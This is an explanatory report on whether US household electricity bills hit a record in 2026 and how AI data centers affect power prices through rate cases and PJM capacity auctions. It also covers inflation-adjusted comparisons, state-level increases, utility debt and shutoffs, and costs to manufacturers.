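# Record US household power bills in 2026 and the part played by AI data centers

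## How does a household power bill work, and how can a data center change it?

In July 2026 news outlets reported that data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and most online services, were driving American power bills to a record. Hafsa Naeem Baig wrote in The News International's *Big tech, AI data centers driving US power bills to record high* (2026) that construction of giant data centers by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had outpaced the supply of electricity. Households paid a record average of $217 that month, according to Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026), which uses data from a price tracker that the news site runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

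How much data centers affect household power bills depends on how the costs of power plants and power lines reach households, which varies by state.

### What the money pays for

A monthly bill is roughly the price of a kilowatt-hour (kWh) times the number of kWh a household uses, plus fixed charges such as a connection fee. One kWh runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour.

A high price does not always mean a high bill, because the bill also depends on how much power a household uses. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in May 2026 by the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, gave forecasts for that summer. A typical household in the Pacific states would pay 26.25 cents per kWh, use 660 kWh a month and owe $173. A typical household in the Mountain states would pay 15.27 cents per kWh but use 1,153 kWh and owe $176. The Pacific bill would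 be 5.6% higher than the summer before, mostly because households would use more power, and the Mountain bill would be 6.4% higher, mostly because the price would rise. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. A data center can raise its neighbors' bills by raising the price of power, but it does not increase how much power they use.

Most electricity price statistics use the average price, which is a utility's revenue divided by the kilowatt-hours it sells. According to EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*, the national average in 2025 was 17.30 cents per kWh for homes, 13.41 cents for commercial customers and 8.62 cents for industrial ones. Homes pay the most because delivering power to them costs more. A factory buys in bulk and can take power at high voltage, so its price is close to the wholesale cost, which is what utilities and retail suppliers pay for power before they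 add local delivery.

At 17.30 cents per kWh, 1,000 kWh costs $173. The table divides that amount using the shares in The Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity and natural gas prices explained*, an undated page on a trade website that attributes the shares to EIA.

| Part of the price | What it pays for | Share | Out of $173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Energy (the kilowatt-hours themselves) and capacity (the promise to be able to supply power when demand peaks) | 56% | $97 |
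| Distribution | The local wires that bring power to homes | 31% | $54 |
| Transmission | The high-voltage grid between regions | 13% | $22 |

The table is a rough guide. Its shares appear to cover all types of customers, and delivering power to homes costs more than delivering it to other customers, so delivery probably makes up a larger part of a household's bill than the table shows. The table has no row for taxes or the cost of state energy programs, though many utilities list them on the bill as separate surcharges.

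### Who sets the charges

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales between states and the rates for interstate transmission (Congressional Research Service, 2025). State commissions regulate what investor-owned utilities charge their retail customers. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which also serve many households, mostly set their own rates.

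A state commission does this work in a proceeding called a rate case. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review that Google's charitable arm helped to fund, set out the steps. The commission adds up the value of the utility's equipment in service, less the depreciation so far. That sum is the rate base. It multiplies the rate base by a rate of return that it considers fair to investors, then adds running costs such as fuel, maintenance and taxes:

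*revenue the utility may collect = rate base × allowed return + operating expenses*

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines that will last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 7%. In the first year, customers owe $70 million for the return and $25 million for depreciation. After 20 years, the lines have lost half their book value, and customers still owe about $60 million a year. Because a utility earns its profit on what it builds, it has a reason to build, and the commission reviews whether the spending was prudent. Between 2021 and 2025, commissions approved 64% of the dollar value of the increases that electric utilities requested, Utility Dive reported from data by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research lab.

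Next the commission divides the total among classes of customers, usually households, businesses and factories. Each class is usually supposed to pay the costs it causes, which the utility estimates from the class's share of demand at peak hours, its share of total electricity use and its number of customers. A factory that connects directly to a high-voltage line, for instance, can argue that it owes nothing for the wires on residential streets. The commission then sets the charges for each class, typically a fixed monthly fee and a price per kWh.

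Assigning costs takes a good deal of judgment. If a utility builds a transmission line because a data center is coming, the commission can assign the cost to the data center or treat the line as part of a grid that everyone uses. The utility also knows far more about its own costs than the commission does, and household advocates know even less than the commission. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite evidence that this imbalance does the most harm to people with low incomes.

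### Two kinds of state

Households pay for generation, the largest item on the bill, in one of two ways. In much of the country, a vertically integrated utility owns both the power plants and the wires and recovers their cost through regulated rates. Elsewhere, the state has separated generation from delivery, and independent companies sell power in a wholesale market. The commission still regulates delivery in those states, because competing companies would have to build duplicate sets of poles and wires.

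In the wholesale market, generators bid the price at which they will run. The grid operator accepts the cheapest bids first until supply meets demand, and the last bid it accepts sets the price for every plant running. Suppose that plants bidding up to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) can cover demand in a given hour. If a new customer then makes the operator use a plant that bid $60, all the plants earn $60. The extra $20 per MWh adds 2 cents to each kWh bought at that price, including by customers whose own demand has not changed.

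The two systems also pass costs on at different speeds. A vertically integrated utility normally has to spend the money on a new plant and win its rate case before the cost appears on bills. The cost then stays there for the plant's useful life, usually decades, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Energy Affordability*. Fuel costs reach bills faster because many utilities recover them through a separate charge that they adjust between rate cases.

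Where customers buy supply from a market, EIA notes that a change in wholesale cost reaches their bills when their contracts renew, so the delay depends on the contract. According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, high capacity prices at PJM began to feed into new supply contracts in June 2025 and pushed up prices in Mid-Atlantic states. PJM runs the largest US grid, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. A market price can fall again at the next renewal, but customers keep paying for a plant in the rate base even if demand is lower than expected.

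Many places mix the two systems. Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere, belongs to PJM, but its main utility, Dominion Energy, owns power plants and recovers their cost through regulated rates. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3, modeled a new data center on Dominion's system. It assumed that 60% of the power would come from PJM's market and the rest from new solar, gas, wind and batteries. The data center company CloudHQ paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

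### How a data center reaches other people's bills

Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative has identified two ways in which data centers raise costs for everyone else, Fortune (2026) reported. One is by raising market prices. When data centers add demand faster than companies add power plants, everyone who buys from that market pays more for energy and for capacity, which PJM buys for a future year at auction. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) points out that the effect crosses state lines, so a household can pay more because of data centers in another state.

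The other way a data center can raise household bills is through the rate case. A utility builds plants, lines and substations for a data center, and the commission lets it spread the cost over all its customers. Households can lose even if the data center pays its share at first, because it may later use less power than planned or leave. They can also lose if it never opens. Data centers often ask for larger grid connections than they need in their early years and fill up with servers gradually, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

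Data centers can also lower other people's bills. Much of a utility's spending goes to fixed costs, which stay the same however much power it sells, so a large new customer can cover part of them. Data centers suit this well because they draw power day and night. Bertolacini and colleagues put their average demand at 80 to 90% of their peak, compared with 30 to 40% for homes. The benefit is most certain where the grid has spare capacity. Bertolacini and colleagues accept that if the utility must build a new plant that costs more than the old ones did, serving the data center can raise the average cost instead. The IEA similarly says that new demand can lower prices in a system with excess supply and raise them where supply is tight.

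All of these effects can happen at once, on the same grid and even on the same bill. For example, a data center might help pay for Virginia's existing wires while raising the price of capacity in New Jersey.

### How much power data centers use

No one meters the electricity use of US data centers as a group. EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys in March and identified 196 companies to approach in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. Until such surveys mature, the best national figures are estimates based on the equipment inside the buildings.

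The most detailed estimates of data centers' electricity use come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In the June 2026 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues estimated that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024, 4.7% of US electricity. They counted the servers and chips that manufacturers had shipped, assumed how long each stays in service and how much power it draws on average, and added an allowance for cooling and other overhead. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

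In *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, Marshall (2026) of E&E News put data centers' current share of US electricity use at about 4.5%. That is too low for 2026 by the lab's own numbers. Smith and colleagues put growth in data center use at 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which works out to about 234 TWh and then 302 TWh. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) gives EIA's national totals as 4,195 TWh for 2025 and a forecast 4,248 TWh for 2026. The shares would then be about 5.6% and 7.1%, although the data center figures for both years rest partly on projected shipments. Other estimates of the current share are lower than 7%. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives 4 to 5%, and the research firm BloombergNEF gives 5.9%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of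 US power by 2035*.

The lab's central estimate for data center electricity use in 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. Data centers would account for about a third of all growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The range is wide largely because outsiders know little about how heavily AI servers are used. Smith and colleagues assumed that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power, and that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030. Raising both figures to 30% lifts the 2030 estimate to 782 TWh. In early 2025 the IEA, using broadly similar methods, had projected only about 430 TWh for 2030.

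Annual totals also understate how much capacity the grid must provide. If data centers use about half of the connection capacity they request, as Smith and colleagues assume, 649 TWh a year would require 148 gigawatts of connections, twice the average draw. The load is also spread unevenly. Texas and Virginia hold roughly 41% of existing data center capacity, according to USAFacts' count from Energy Department data that the department has since retired.

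AI is only part of this load, and no one has measured how large a part. Data centers also run streaming, cloud storage and ordinary business software. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) gives no separate figure for AI because its underlying data do not allow one. The Berkeley lab found that about one in seven US servers had AI chips or similar accelerators in 2024. These servers draw much more power than ordinary ones, so their share of the electricity was certainly higher. The IEA found that worldwide electricity use at data centers built for AI rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of US data center electricity by 2030, not counting the cooling and network equipment that serve them.

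## Did household power bills reach a record in 2026?

Household power bills reached a record in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. The first estimate of the average bill for July 2026 was the highest yet, about 1% above July 2025. Prices in general rose faster, so after inflation the estimate was slightly lower than a year earlier. In August, however, household spending on power was more than 10% higher than in August 2025, mostly because people used more power in hotter weather.

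### Where the July claim came from

The News International published its "record high" headline on July 8, four weeks before Heatmap had a figure for the month. Baig wrote that utility bills were surging for consumers and local businesses, but she gave no national household bill for any month. Her figures came from a Reuters report by Laila Kearney. Other outlets reprinted that report under headlines without the word "record", including Inside Retail (*How are data centers driving up manufacturers power costs*) and Hiru News (*Big Tech data centres are driving up power bills*).

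Kearney's Reuters report was about factories. It drew on federal price data and interviews with nearly a dozen manufacturers and industry advocates, and its main example was an Ohio brick maker whose electricity costs had risen 90% in a year. It gave household price increases for only two states, Pennsylvania (14%) and Ohio (9%), over the 12 months to December 2025. The only record it mentioned was for peak demand on the PJM grid during a heat wave.

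Baig also wrote that demand was driving wholesale electricity costs to historic highs, a claim that does not appear in Kearney's report. But the August data in EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) show that wholesale energy prices at eastern and central trading hubs, including PJM's, were near the bottom of their range for the previous 12 months, while prices at western hubs reached the top of theirs. Kearney did report a rise in PJM's capacity price, from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024 to $329.17.

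### The $217 bill

Heatmap published the national household figure on August 6. It was $217 for July, up from $177 in June and $215 in July 2025. The price was about 19 cents per kWh, almost the same as in June, so nearly all of the $40 increase came from households using more power, as they normally do in July.

Heatmap called the $217 an all-time high, although its data begin only in January 2020. The figure is very probably still a record in dollars if earlier years are included, because power was cheaper then. Forrester, Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues (2026), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) and the consultancy Brattle, found that the average price for all customers rose 39% between 2010 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, mostly after 2019.

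After adjusting for inflation, the July 2026 bill was not a record. It was $2, or 0.9%, higher than a year earlier, while consumer prices rose 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The July 2025 bill of $215 was worth about $222 in July 2026 dollars, so the new bill was 2.4% lower in real terms. Gasoline, up 24.6%, accounted for a good part of the inflation, but even without food and energy, prices rose 2.5%, more than the bill did.

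All of this depends on an estimate that Heatmap made within a week of the month's end, before any agency had collected the July data. According to Heatmap's *Data Collection and Estimation Methodology*, the researchers take the standard household plan and all extra charges from the published rate books of most large utilities. They use figures from state regulators or agencies in 14 states and EIA's monthly survey for smaller utilities, then calculate the bill for a household with average usage.

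The rates are mostly known right away, but the usage is not, because EIA's survey results arrive about three months late. For most utilities, the researchers estimate the missing usage from the usual seasonal pattern. If the latest reported month is April, and a utility's July sales since 2020 have averaged 1.5 times its April sales, they estimate this July's sales at 1.5 times this April's, whatever the weather in July. They use actual demand on the grid for only 17 utility territories, all in the regions run by PJM and two grid operators in the middle of the country.

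Some evidence suggests that this method put July too low. BLS found that household electricity prices rose 4.2% in the year to July. If the bill rose only 0.9%, households must have used about 3% less power than in July 2025. But Texas set a record for peak demand in July 2026, and EIA later described the summer as hot. Heatmap's own price rose less than the BLS index, which may explain part of the gap between the price and bill increases. Heatmap replaces its projections when reported usage comes in, and an upward revision of 2.5% would be enough to put the July bill above the previous July's after inflation.

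The national dollar figure is also higher than a plain average per household would be. According to Heatmap's *Electricity Price Hub*, it is an average of utilities' bills weighted by their sales, so places where people use a lot of power count for more. For example, suppose two utilities each have a million households. At one, the typical household uses 1,500 kWh at 15 cents and pays $225. At the other, it uses 500 kWh at 30 cents and pays $150. The average household pays $187.50, but weighting by sales gives $206.25. The weighting should matter much less for the change from one July to the next.

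### What the federal figures show

EIA calculates an average bill from household sales, the number of customer accounts and the average price. EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025) gives $144 a month for 2024 as a whole, while the average for that summer was $178. A July bill therefore looks alarming beside an annual average, and the fair comparison is with earlier summers. EIA published these figures in May 2026, none of them adjusted for inflation:

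| June to August | Usage (kWh a month) | Price (cents per kWh) | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,071 | 13.86 | $148 |
| 2022 | 1,098 | 15.48 | $170 |
| 2023 | 1,044 | 15.94 | $166 |
| 2024 | 1,078 | 16.54 | $178 |
| 2025 | 1,058 | 17.51 | $185 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,076 | 18.27 | $197 |

Record summer bills in dollar terms are common. Bills exceeded those of every earlier summer in the table in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and EIA expected them to do so again in 2026. The exception was 2023, when the bill fell by $4 because households used 5% less power, which outweighed a 3% rise in price. The 6.0% increase forecast for 2026 was larger than inflation, and would be about 2.5% in real terms if general prices rise 3.4%.

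Federal agencies also publish two different prices for household power. BLS's *Average Price* (2026) gives 19.7 cents per kWh for July 2026, up from 18.9 cents a year earlier. EIA's monthly data give a household price of 18.16 cents for August, up 3.4%. The BLS price barely moved over the summer, so the one-month difference does not explain the 1.5-cent gap.

The two agencies measure different things. The BLS average price covers 75 urban areas and includes federal, state and local taxes. The Energy Department collects the prices for it by mail questionnaire. EIA calculates its average price by dividing revenue by sales, rather than collecting household rates. It estimates both figures for the whole country, including rural areas, from a monthly sample of about 450 utilities and other suppliers. BLS advises people to use its average price for the level in a given month and its price index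 for changes over time. In July, the BLS average price and index both rose 4.2%.

EIA's average price also changes with the weather. If a household pays a fixed fee of $15 a month, the fee adds 1.40 cents per kWh to the average price at 1,075 kWh but only 1.30 cents at 1,150 kWh. A hot month can lower the average price by about half a percent without any change in rates. This may be why EIA's price rose 3.4% in the year to August while the electricity index in BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) rose 3.8%. Some utilities charge higher rates as usage climbs, which would instead raise EIA's average in a hot month.

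### How much came from price and how much from usage

EIA's August figures, released on October 23, make it possible to separate the two causes of a higher bill. The household price rose 3.4% over August 2025 and household sales rose 7.9%. Spending is price times sales:

*1.034 × 1.079 = 1.116*

Households as a group therefore spent about $30.4 billion, up 11.6% from $27.3 billion. Roughly 30% of the increase came from higher prices and 70% from greater electricity use. In May, EIA had expected nearly the reverse for the summer, with prices rising 4.3% and usage 1.7%, so that price would account for about 70% of the increase in the average bill.

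The volume figure includes new customers as well as higher usage in existing homes. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, drawing on EIA's annual survey, lists 143.1 million residential customers nationwide, which matches EIA's data for 2024. If that number has grown by 1% a year since then, the average household used about 1,150 kWh in August 2026 and paid about $208, up from about $189 in August 2025. That is a rise of roughly 10%, or about 7% after inflation. The 1% growth rate is an assumption, but at any plausible rate the average bill still rose clearly after inflation.

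Hotter weather explains most of the extra usage. Forecasters measure the need for air conditioning in cooling degree days, the number of degrees by which a day's average temperature exceeds 65°F. A day that averages 78°F counts as 13 cooling degree days. EIA found that 45 states and Washington, D.C., had more cooling degree days than in August 2025, with increases of 72% in Maryland and Rhode Island. Oregon and Washington state had 20% fewer.

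August 2025 was mild, with 9.1% less cooling demand than August 2024, Utility Dive reported, so some of the 2026 increase was a return from an unusually low level. Prices rose 6.1% in the year to August 2025, on the figures EIA published at the time. They rose more slowly over the following year, even though household spending jumped.

Data centers do not affect how much power their neighbors use, so they can have contributed only to the part of the August increase that came from higher prices, $6 or $7 of the roughly $20 added to the average bill. That amount is not an estimate of what data centers cost households, or even an upper limit, because other costs also changed during the year. If some of them fell, they would have offset part of any increase that data centers caused.

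### The forecast of a record summer

A more careful prediction of a record had appeared in June. CBS News' *Electricity costs expected to hit record high this summer, new analysis finds* (2026) reported a forecast by the National Energy Assistance Directors Association (NEADA), which represents the state officials who run a federal program that helps poorer households with energy bills. NEADA's *Summer Residential Cooling Outlook* (2026) predicted that the average household would spend $792 on electricity from June to September, up 10.5% from $717 in 2025. NEADA based this on EIA price trends and federal projections of cooling demand. It was also asking Congress to raise the program's funding from $4.1 billion to $7 billion.

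NEADA's total averages $198 a month, almost the same as EIA's forecast of $197 for June to August. NEADA's growth rate is higher because its 2025 figure is lower, at $179 a month compared with EIA's $185. NEADA's season includes September, which is cooler, but that should lower the average in both years. NEADA evidently expected a bigger increase in usage than EIA did.

That expectation proved right in August. The estimated 10% rise in the average household's bill is very close to NEADA's forecast for the season, but one month out of four cannot confirm the forecast, particularly when the previous August was so mild. Heatmap's first estimates for June and July add up to $394, so August and September would have to average $199 for the total to reach $792. The August bill calculated from EIA's data is higher, at about $208, but it is an average per household and Heatmap's figures are weighted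 by sales, so the two cannot be combined exactly.

NEADA forecast that a summer's electricity would cost 39% more than in 2020, when it cost about $570. After adjusting for inflation, the increase is about 7% in one part of NEADA's document and 8.6% in another, so most of the rise since 2020 reflects general inflation.

### The longer view

Household electricity prices rose 33% in nominal terms between 2019 and 2025, outpacing inflation, Utility Dive reported from LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a periodic data update. Forrester and colleagues put the increase for all customers at 29% in nominal terms and 3% in real terms, which implies general inflation of about 25%. After adjusting for that inflation, household electricity prices rose roughly 6%.

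According to the LBNL update, the average power price for all customers rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, which accounts for almost all of the net real increase over six years. Forrester and colleagues found that the 2025 average was still 6% lower in real terms than in 2010, so it was not a record.

Bills do not follow prices exactly, since usage changes from year to year. CBS News cited an analysis by PowerLines, a nonprofit that works on utility bills, which found that the average monthly bill rose about 23% between 2019 and 2024, without adjusting for inflation.

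Household electricity prices kept rising somewhat faster than inflation during 2026. The BLS electricity index was up 4.2% in the year to July, 0.8 percentage points more than consumer prices as a whole, and 4.4% in the year to September. It rose another 0.9% from September to October, seasonally adjusted. BLS could not calculate a 12-month change for October because a lapse in federal funding had stopped it from collecting data in October 2025.

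On November 10, EIA forecast an average household price of 18.2 cents per kWh for 2026 and 18.7 cents for 2027. The same table gives 17.2 cents for 2025, slightly below the 17.30 cents that EIA gives elsewhere. The price would rise by about 6% in 2026 and a little under 3% in 2027, before adjusting for inflation. The 2027 increase would add about $5 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. If inflation stayed at July's rate of 3.4%, the 2027 price would fall slightly in real terms. EIA also expects a milder summer in 2027 and lower household demand, so the average bill could rise by less than the price.

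## Which households and businesses have been hit hardest?

Early in 2026, electricity prices rose fastest in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, all on the PJM grid. By August, Hawaii and Georgia had the steepest increases, and prices were falling in four states. Factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania had larger percentage increases than households there. Higher bills hurt people with low incomes most, but the best national counts of debts and shutoffs date from 2024, before most of these increases.

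### Where prices rose most

The table shows changes in the average price for all customers, including businesses, not adjusted for inflation. The November figures come from Utility Dive, the February figures from Facilities Dive (2026) and the August figures from the EIA.

| 12 months to | United States | Among the steepest increases |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6.8% | Washington, D.C. 25.9%, Pennsylvania 20.3%, Ohio 18.6% |
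| February 2026 | 9.0% | Virginia 26.3%, Ohio 21.9%, Pennsylvania 19.5% |
| August 2026 | 5.1% | Hawaii 25.6%, Georgia 17.3%, Washington, D.C. 14.0% |

The increases in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania had slowed by August. Washington, D.C., had the third-largest increase that month, 14.0%, so none of the three states can have exceeded that. One likely reason is that PJM's high capacity prices began to reach customers in June 2025, so the August 2025 prices used for comparison already included some of them. February was also unusually cold in the East, and wholesale power and gas prices there swung widely.

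Virginia and Ohio have had data center building booms, according to *Electric prices jump 9% year over year* (Jaffe, 2026). Georgia has had one too, but Hawaii has not, so a steep increase alone does not show that data centers caused it.

Prices can also fall quickly. In February, Connecticut had the highest average price outside Hawaii and Alaska, at 27.6 cents per kWh. In August, its price was 18.2% lower than a year earlier and below the prices in California, Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

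Some of the largest percentage increases started from low prices. Virginia's average for 2025 was 11.41 cents per kWh, compared with 13.63 cents nationally, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Average U.S. Electricity Prices*, which uses EIA data. A 26.3% increase would add 3 cents to Virginia's average. In Massachusetts, the same 3 cents would be an increase of about 11% on August's price of 26.42 cents.

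In September, the latest month with separate figures for households, New York's household price was 28.42 cents, up 4.2% in a year, while the national price rose only 0.7%, according to Observer Today's *State electric prices 56% higher than U.S. average* (2026). Since September 2019, household prices had risen 51.8% in New York and 38.1% nationally, without adjusting for inflation. The 0.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the BLS electricity index, which rose 4.4% over the same 12 months. Fixed monthly fees can't explain a gap that large, so one month of EIA data is weak evidence that household prices have stopped rising.

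### High prices and high bills

States with the highest power prices often do not have the highest bills, because bills also depend on usage. For summer 2026, EIA forecast slightly higher bills in the Mountain states than in the Pacific states, where power costs far more per kilowatt-hour. Usage also affects how fast bills grow. EIA expected the Pacific price to be 37% higher than in summer 2021 but the bill to be only 23% higher, because the average household would buy 10% less power. In the Mountain states, where usage would fall by only 3%, a 25% higher price would raise the bill by 21%.

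Alabama also has high bills despite fairly cheap power. Its average price for all customers in 2025 was 12.62 cents per kilowatt-hour, below the national average. But its household bills are among the highest in the contiguous United States, according to *Thirteen million electric shutoffs as industry posts record profits*, from the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group often critical of utilities. Homes in Alabama need a lot of air conditioning, and many also use electricity for heating.

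When the price of power rises, bills go up more for households that use more of it. At EIA's forecast usage, an increase of one cent per kWh would add $11.53 to the average household's monthly bill in the Mountain region and $6.60 in the Pacific region.

### Ohio's uneven records

Even within one state, household power bills reached record highs in some cities in July 2026 but not in others. Signal Ohio (2026) took these figures from a state survey of utility rates, which calculates the bill for a household that uses 900 kWh a month. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

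| City | July 2026 bill | Compared with earlier bills |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus | $198.53 | About $1 below the May 2024 record |
| Cleveland | $189 | Record |
| Dayton | $188 | Record |
| Akron | $184 | Record |
| Toledo | $175 | About $6 below the June 2023 record |
| Cincinnati | $171 | About $1 below the record |

Columbus had the highest bill of the six without setting a record, while Akron set a record with a bill $14 lower.

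The survey calculates bills using the same usage every month, so it measures changes in rates and leaves out the effect of the weather. Households normally use more power in July than in May, so a typical Columbus household probably did pay more in July 2026 than in May 2024. The survey begins in 2015 and excludes customers who chose their own supplier or whose town buys power for them.

Statewide, the July bill was 12% higher than a year earlier and 62% higher than a decade earlier. Consumer prices rose about 39% over that decade, so the real increase was about 17%. Most of the increase came from generation. AEP Ohio, the Columbus utility, told Signal Ohio that its average customer's generation costs had risen 103% in five years. The company owns wires but no power plants, so it has an interest in attributing higher bills to generation. However, the state survey also shows that generation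 costs rose the most.

### Debts and shutoffs

Low-income households spend an average of 8.6% of their income on energy, compared with 3.0% for other households, according to NEADA's *Energy Hardship Project* (2026). These figures cover all home energy, including heating fuel, so the share spent on electricity alone is smaller. An extra $20 a month, roughly the increase in the average power bill in August, would be 1% of income for a household earning $24,000 a year and 0.2% for one earning $120,000.

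In February 2026 NEADA estimated that 21.5 million households, about one in six, were behind on their energy bills. S&P Global's *Utility bill debt, service shut-offs set to rise* (2025) gave NEADA's figure as 16% of households but described the debts as electricity bills. It is therefore unclear how many owe money for power and how many for gas.

NEADA's $17.4 billion total for household utility debt dates from August 2024. Divided among 21.5 million households, it would come to about $810 each, but the debt may well have grown since then. In October 2026 the Climate and Community Institute's *Erasing Electricity Bill Debt to Provide Relief to Millions and Green Utilities* proposed a $20 billion federal program to pay off overdue power bills.

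Energy debt affects wealthy states too. In Massachusetts, where power prices are high, it was straining 800,000 utility customers, according to *'It's a stressful life'* (Wolman, 2026). In Pennsylvania, more than half of the electric customers whom utilities had confirmed as eligible for bill assistance in 2024 did not take part, according to *Help with utility bills is available in Pennsylvania* (Litvak, 2026). Customers in the assistance program at Duquesne Light, Pittsburgh's utility, had an average monthly bill of $55 that year, compared with $138 for all its household customers.

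Some families pay the power bill by going without other things, so the number in debt understates the hardship. The share of households that had trouble affording energy rose from 27% in 2020 to 33% in 2024, according to *New data shows alarming rise in home energy insecurity* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for people with low incomes. It also reports that nearly a quarter of households cut back on food or medicine to pay for energy. The rates were highest in the South.

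The federal government only recently began counting shutoffs. According to EIA's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026), utilities cut off household electricity for nonpayment 13.4 million times in 2024, or about 9 times for every 100 customers. They sent 94.9 million final notices and restored service 11.4 million times. Utilities serving 93.5% of household customers answered the survey.

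The 13.4 million shutoffs affected a smaller number of households, because a customer can lose power several times in a year. In December 2025 NEADA's director, Mark Wolfe, expected the number of families shut off to rise from about 3.5 million to 4 million. If 3.5 million was about right for 2024, those families lost power almost four times each on average. Customers who prepay can be cut off that often, because they lose service whenever their balance runs out. But an average that high seems unlikely for the whole country, so NEADA's estimate of families may be too low.

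Shutoffs are concentrated in a few states where power is fairly cheap. The Energy and Policy Institute's *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information* ranked investor-owned utilities by shutoffs per 100 customers in 2024. Public Service Company of Oklahoma had the highest rate, at 58, followed by two Texas companies, CenterPoint at 38 and Oncor at 36. The average price for all customers in 2025 was 9.50 cents per kWh in Oklahoma and 10.18 cents in Texas, well below the national average. The city-owned utility in Los Angeles, which has banned shutoffs for low-income and older customers, reported only 954 shutoffs all year.

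The ranking omits AEP Texas, which did not report its shutoffs, and two Louisiana utilities whose figures had discrepancies. Still, the differences between utilities are large enough to suggest that state rules and company policies matter a great deal, along with customers' incomes and bills. All of these shutoffs happened before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers, so those prices cannot have caused them.

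### Factories and other businesses

Nationally, factories had the largest percentage increase in power prices in the year to August 2026, but the increases in cents per kWh were almost the same for factories, other businesses and households. The table uses EIA's figures, and the increases in cents are calculated from its percentages. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Customers | Price in August 2026 (cents per kWh) | Increase in a year | Increase in cents | Increase in the year to February 2026 |
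|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 18.16 | 3.4% | 0.60 | 7.4% |
| Commercial | 14.47 | 4.3% | 0.60 | 10.7% |
| Industrial | 9.64 | 7.3% | 0.66 | 8.6% |
| All customers | 14.87 | 5.1% | 0.72 | 9.0% |

An extra 0.6 cents per kWh is a bigger percentage increase for a factory because factories pay much less per kWh. The average price for all customers rose by more cents than the price for any of the three groups, because households, which pay the most per kWh, bought a larger share of the power in the hot August of 2026.

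The commercial figures are a poor guide to what shops and offices pay. EIA counts most data centers as commercial customers, and a large data center usually pays less per kWh than a small business. As data centers buy more power, they can hold down the commercial average even while prices rise for other commercial customers.

Industrial electricity prices rose much more in parts of the PJM region. They increased 31% in Pennsylvania and 26% in Ohio in the year to December 2025, compared with 7% nationwide, according to Kearney's Reuters report, which Inside Retail reprinted. Those increases were two to three times the increases for households in the same states.

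Belden Brick, the Ohio company whose power costs rose 90%, told Reuters that the main cause was its monthly capacity charge, which rose from $1,600 to $12,000. If that extra $10,400 accounts for more than half of the 90% increase, Belden's total bill is now less than about $44,000 a month, and capacity makes up more than a quarter of it. Capacity charges for Plaskolite, which makes plastic products in Pennsylvania and Ohio, rose from $200,000 to $1.2 million a year.

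Reuters spoke to manufacturers and industry advocates who had reason to complain, so these companies are not a random sample. But the state price data also show that electricity prices rose by a much larger percentage for factories than for households.

Capacity prices rose mainly because data center demand outpaced new supply. The increase affects factories more than households, partly because capacity makes up a larger share of a factory's bill. According to Kearney's sources, it is about 10% of a household bill and up to about 30% of a manufacturer's. Much of a household's bill pays for local wires, which don't cost more when capacity prices rise. If capacity prices rise by half, a household's bill goes up about 5%, while a manufacturer's can go up about 15%.

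The other reason is how customers pay for capacity. A large factory has a meter that records how much power it draws during the grid's peak hours, and its supplier often charges it for capacity separately, at PJM's current price. A factory that draws one megawatt during those hours would owe about $870 for 30 days at the 2024 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, and about $9,900 at $329.17. Its bill can jump as soon as a new capacity price takes effect in June.

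Most households instead pay a price per kWh that already includes capacity. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, utilities use a series of auctions to buy power for customers who have not chosen a supplier, then blend the auction prices, so a higher capacity price reaches those households gradually.

A factory that pays for capacity separately can lower its later charges by using less power at peak times, but this may be expensive or disruptive. Tosoh SMD, an Ohio maker of materials for electronics, is considering more production on the night shift, which is hard to staff. Plaskolite is considering generating its own power from natural gas.

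The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Reuters Shows the Real Cost of Getting Forecasts Wrong* (2026) argued that the underlying problem was unverified forecasts of new customers' demand, rather than the customers themselves, because these forecasts raise costs for factories before the demand exists. Belden has raised its brick prices by 4%, but its profits have still fallen. Households can pay for a factory's higher power costs when they buy its products, even if their own electricity bills stay the same.

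## What besides data centers has pushed bills up?

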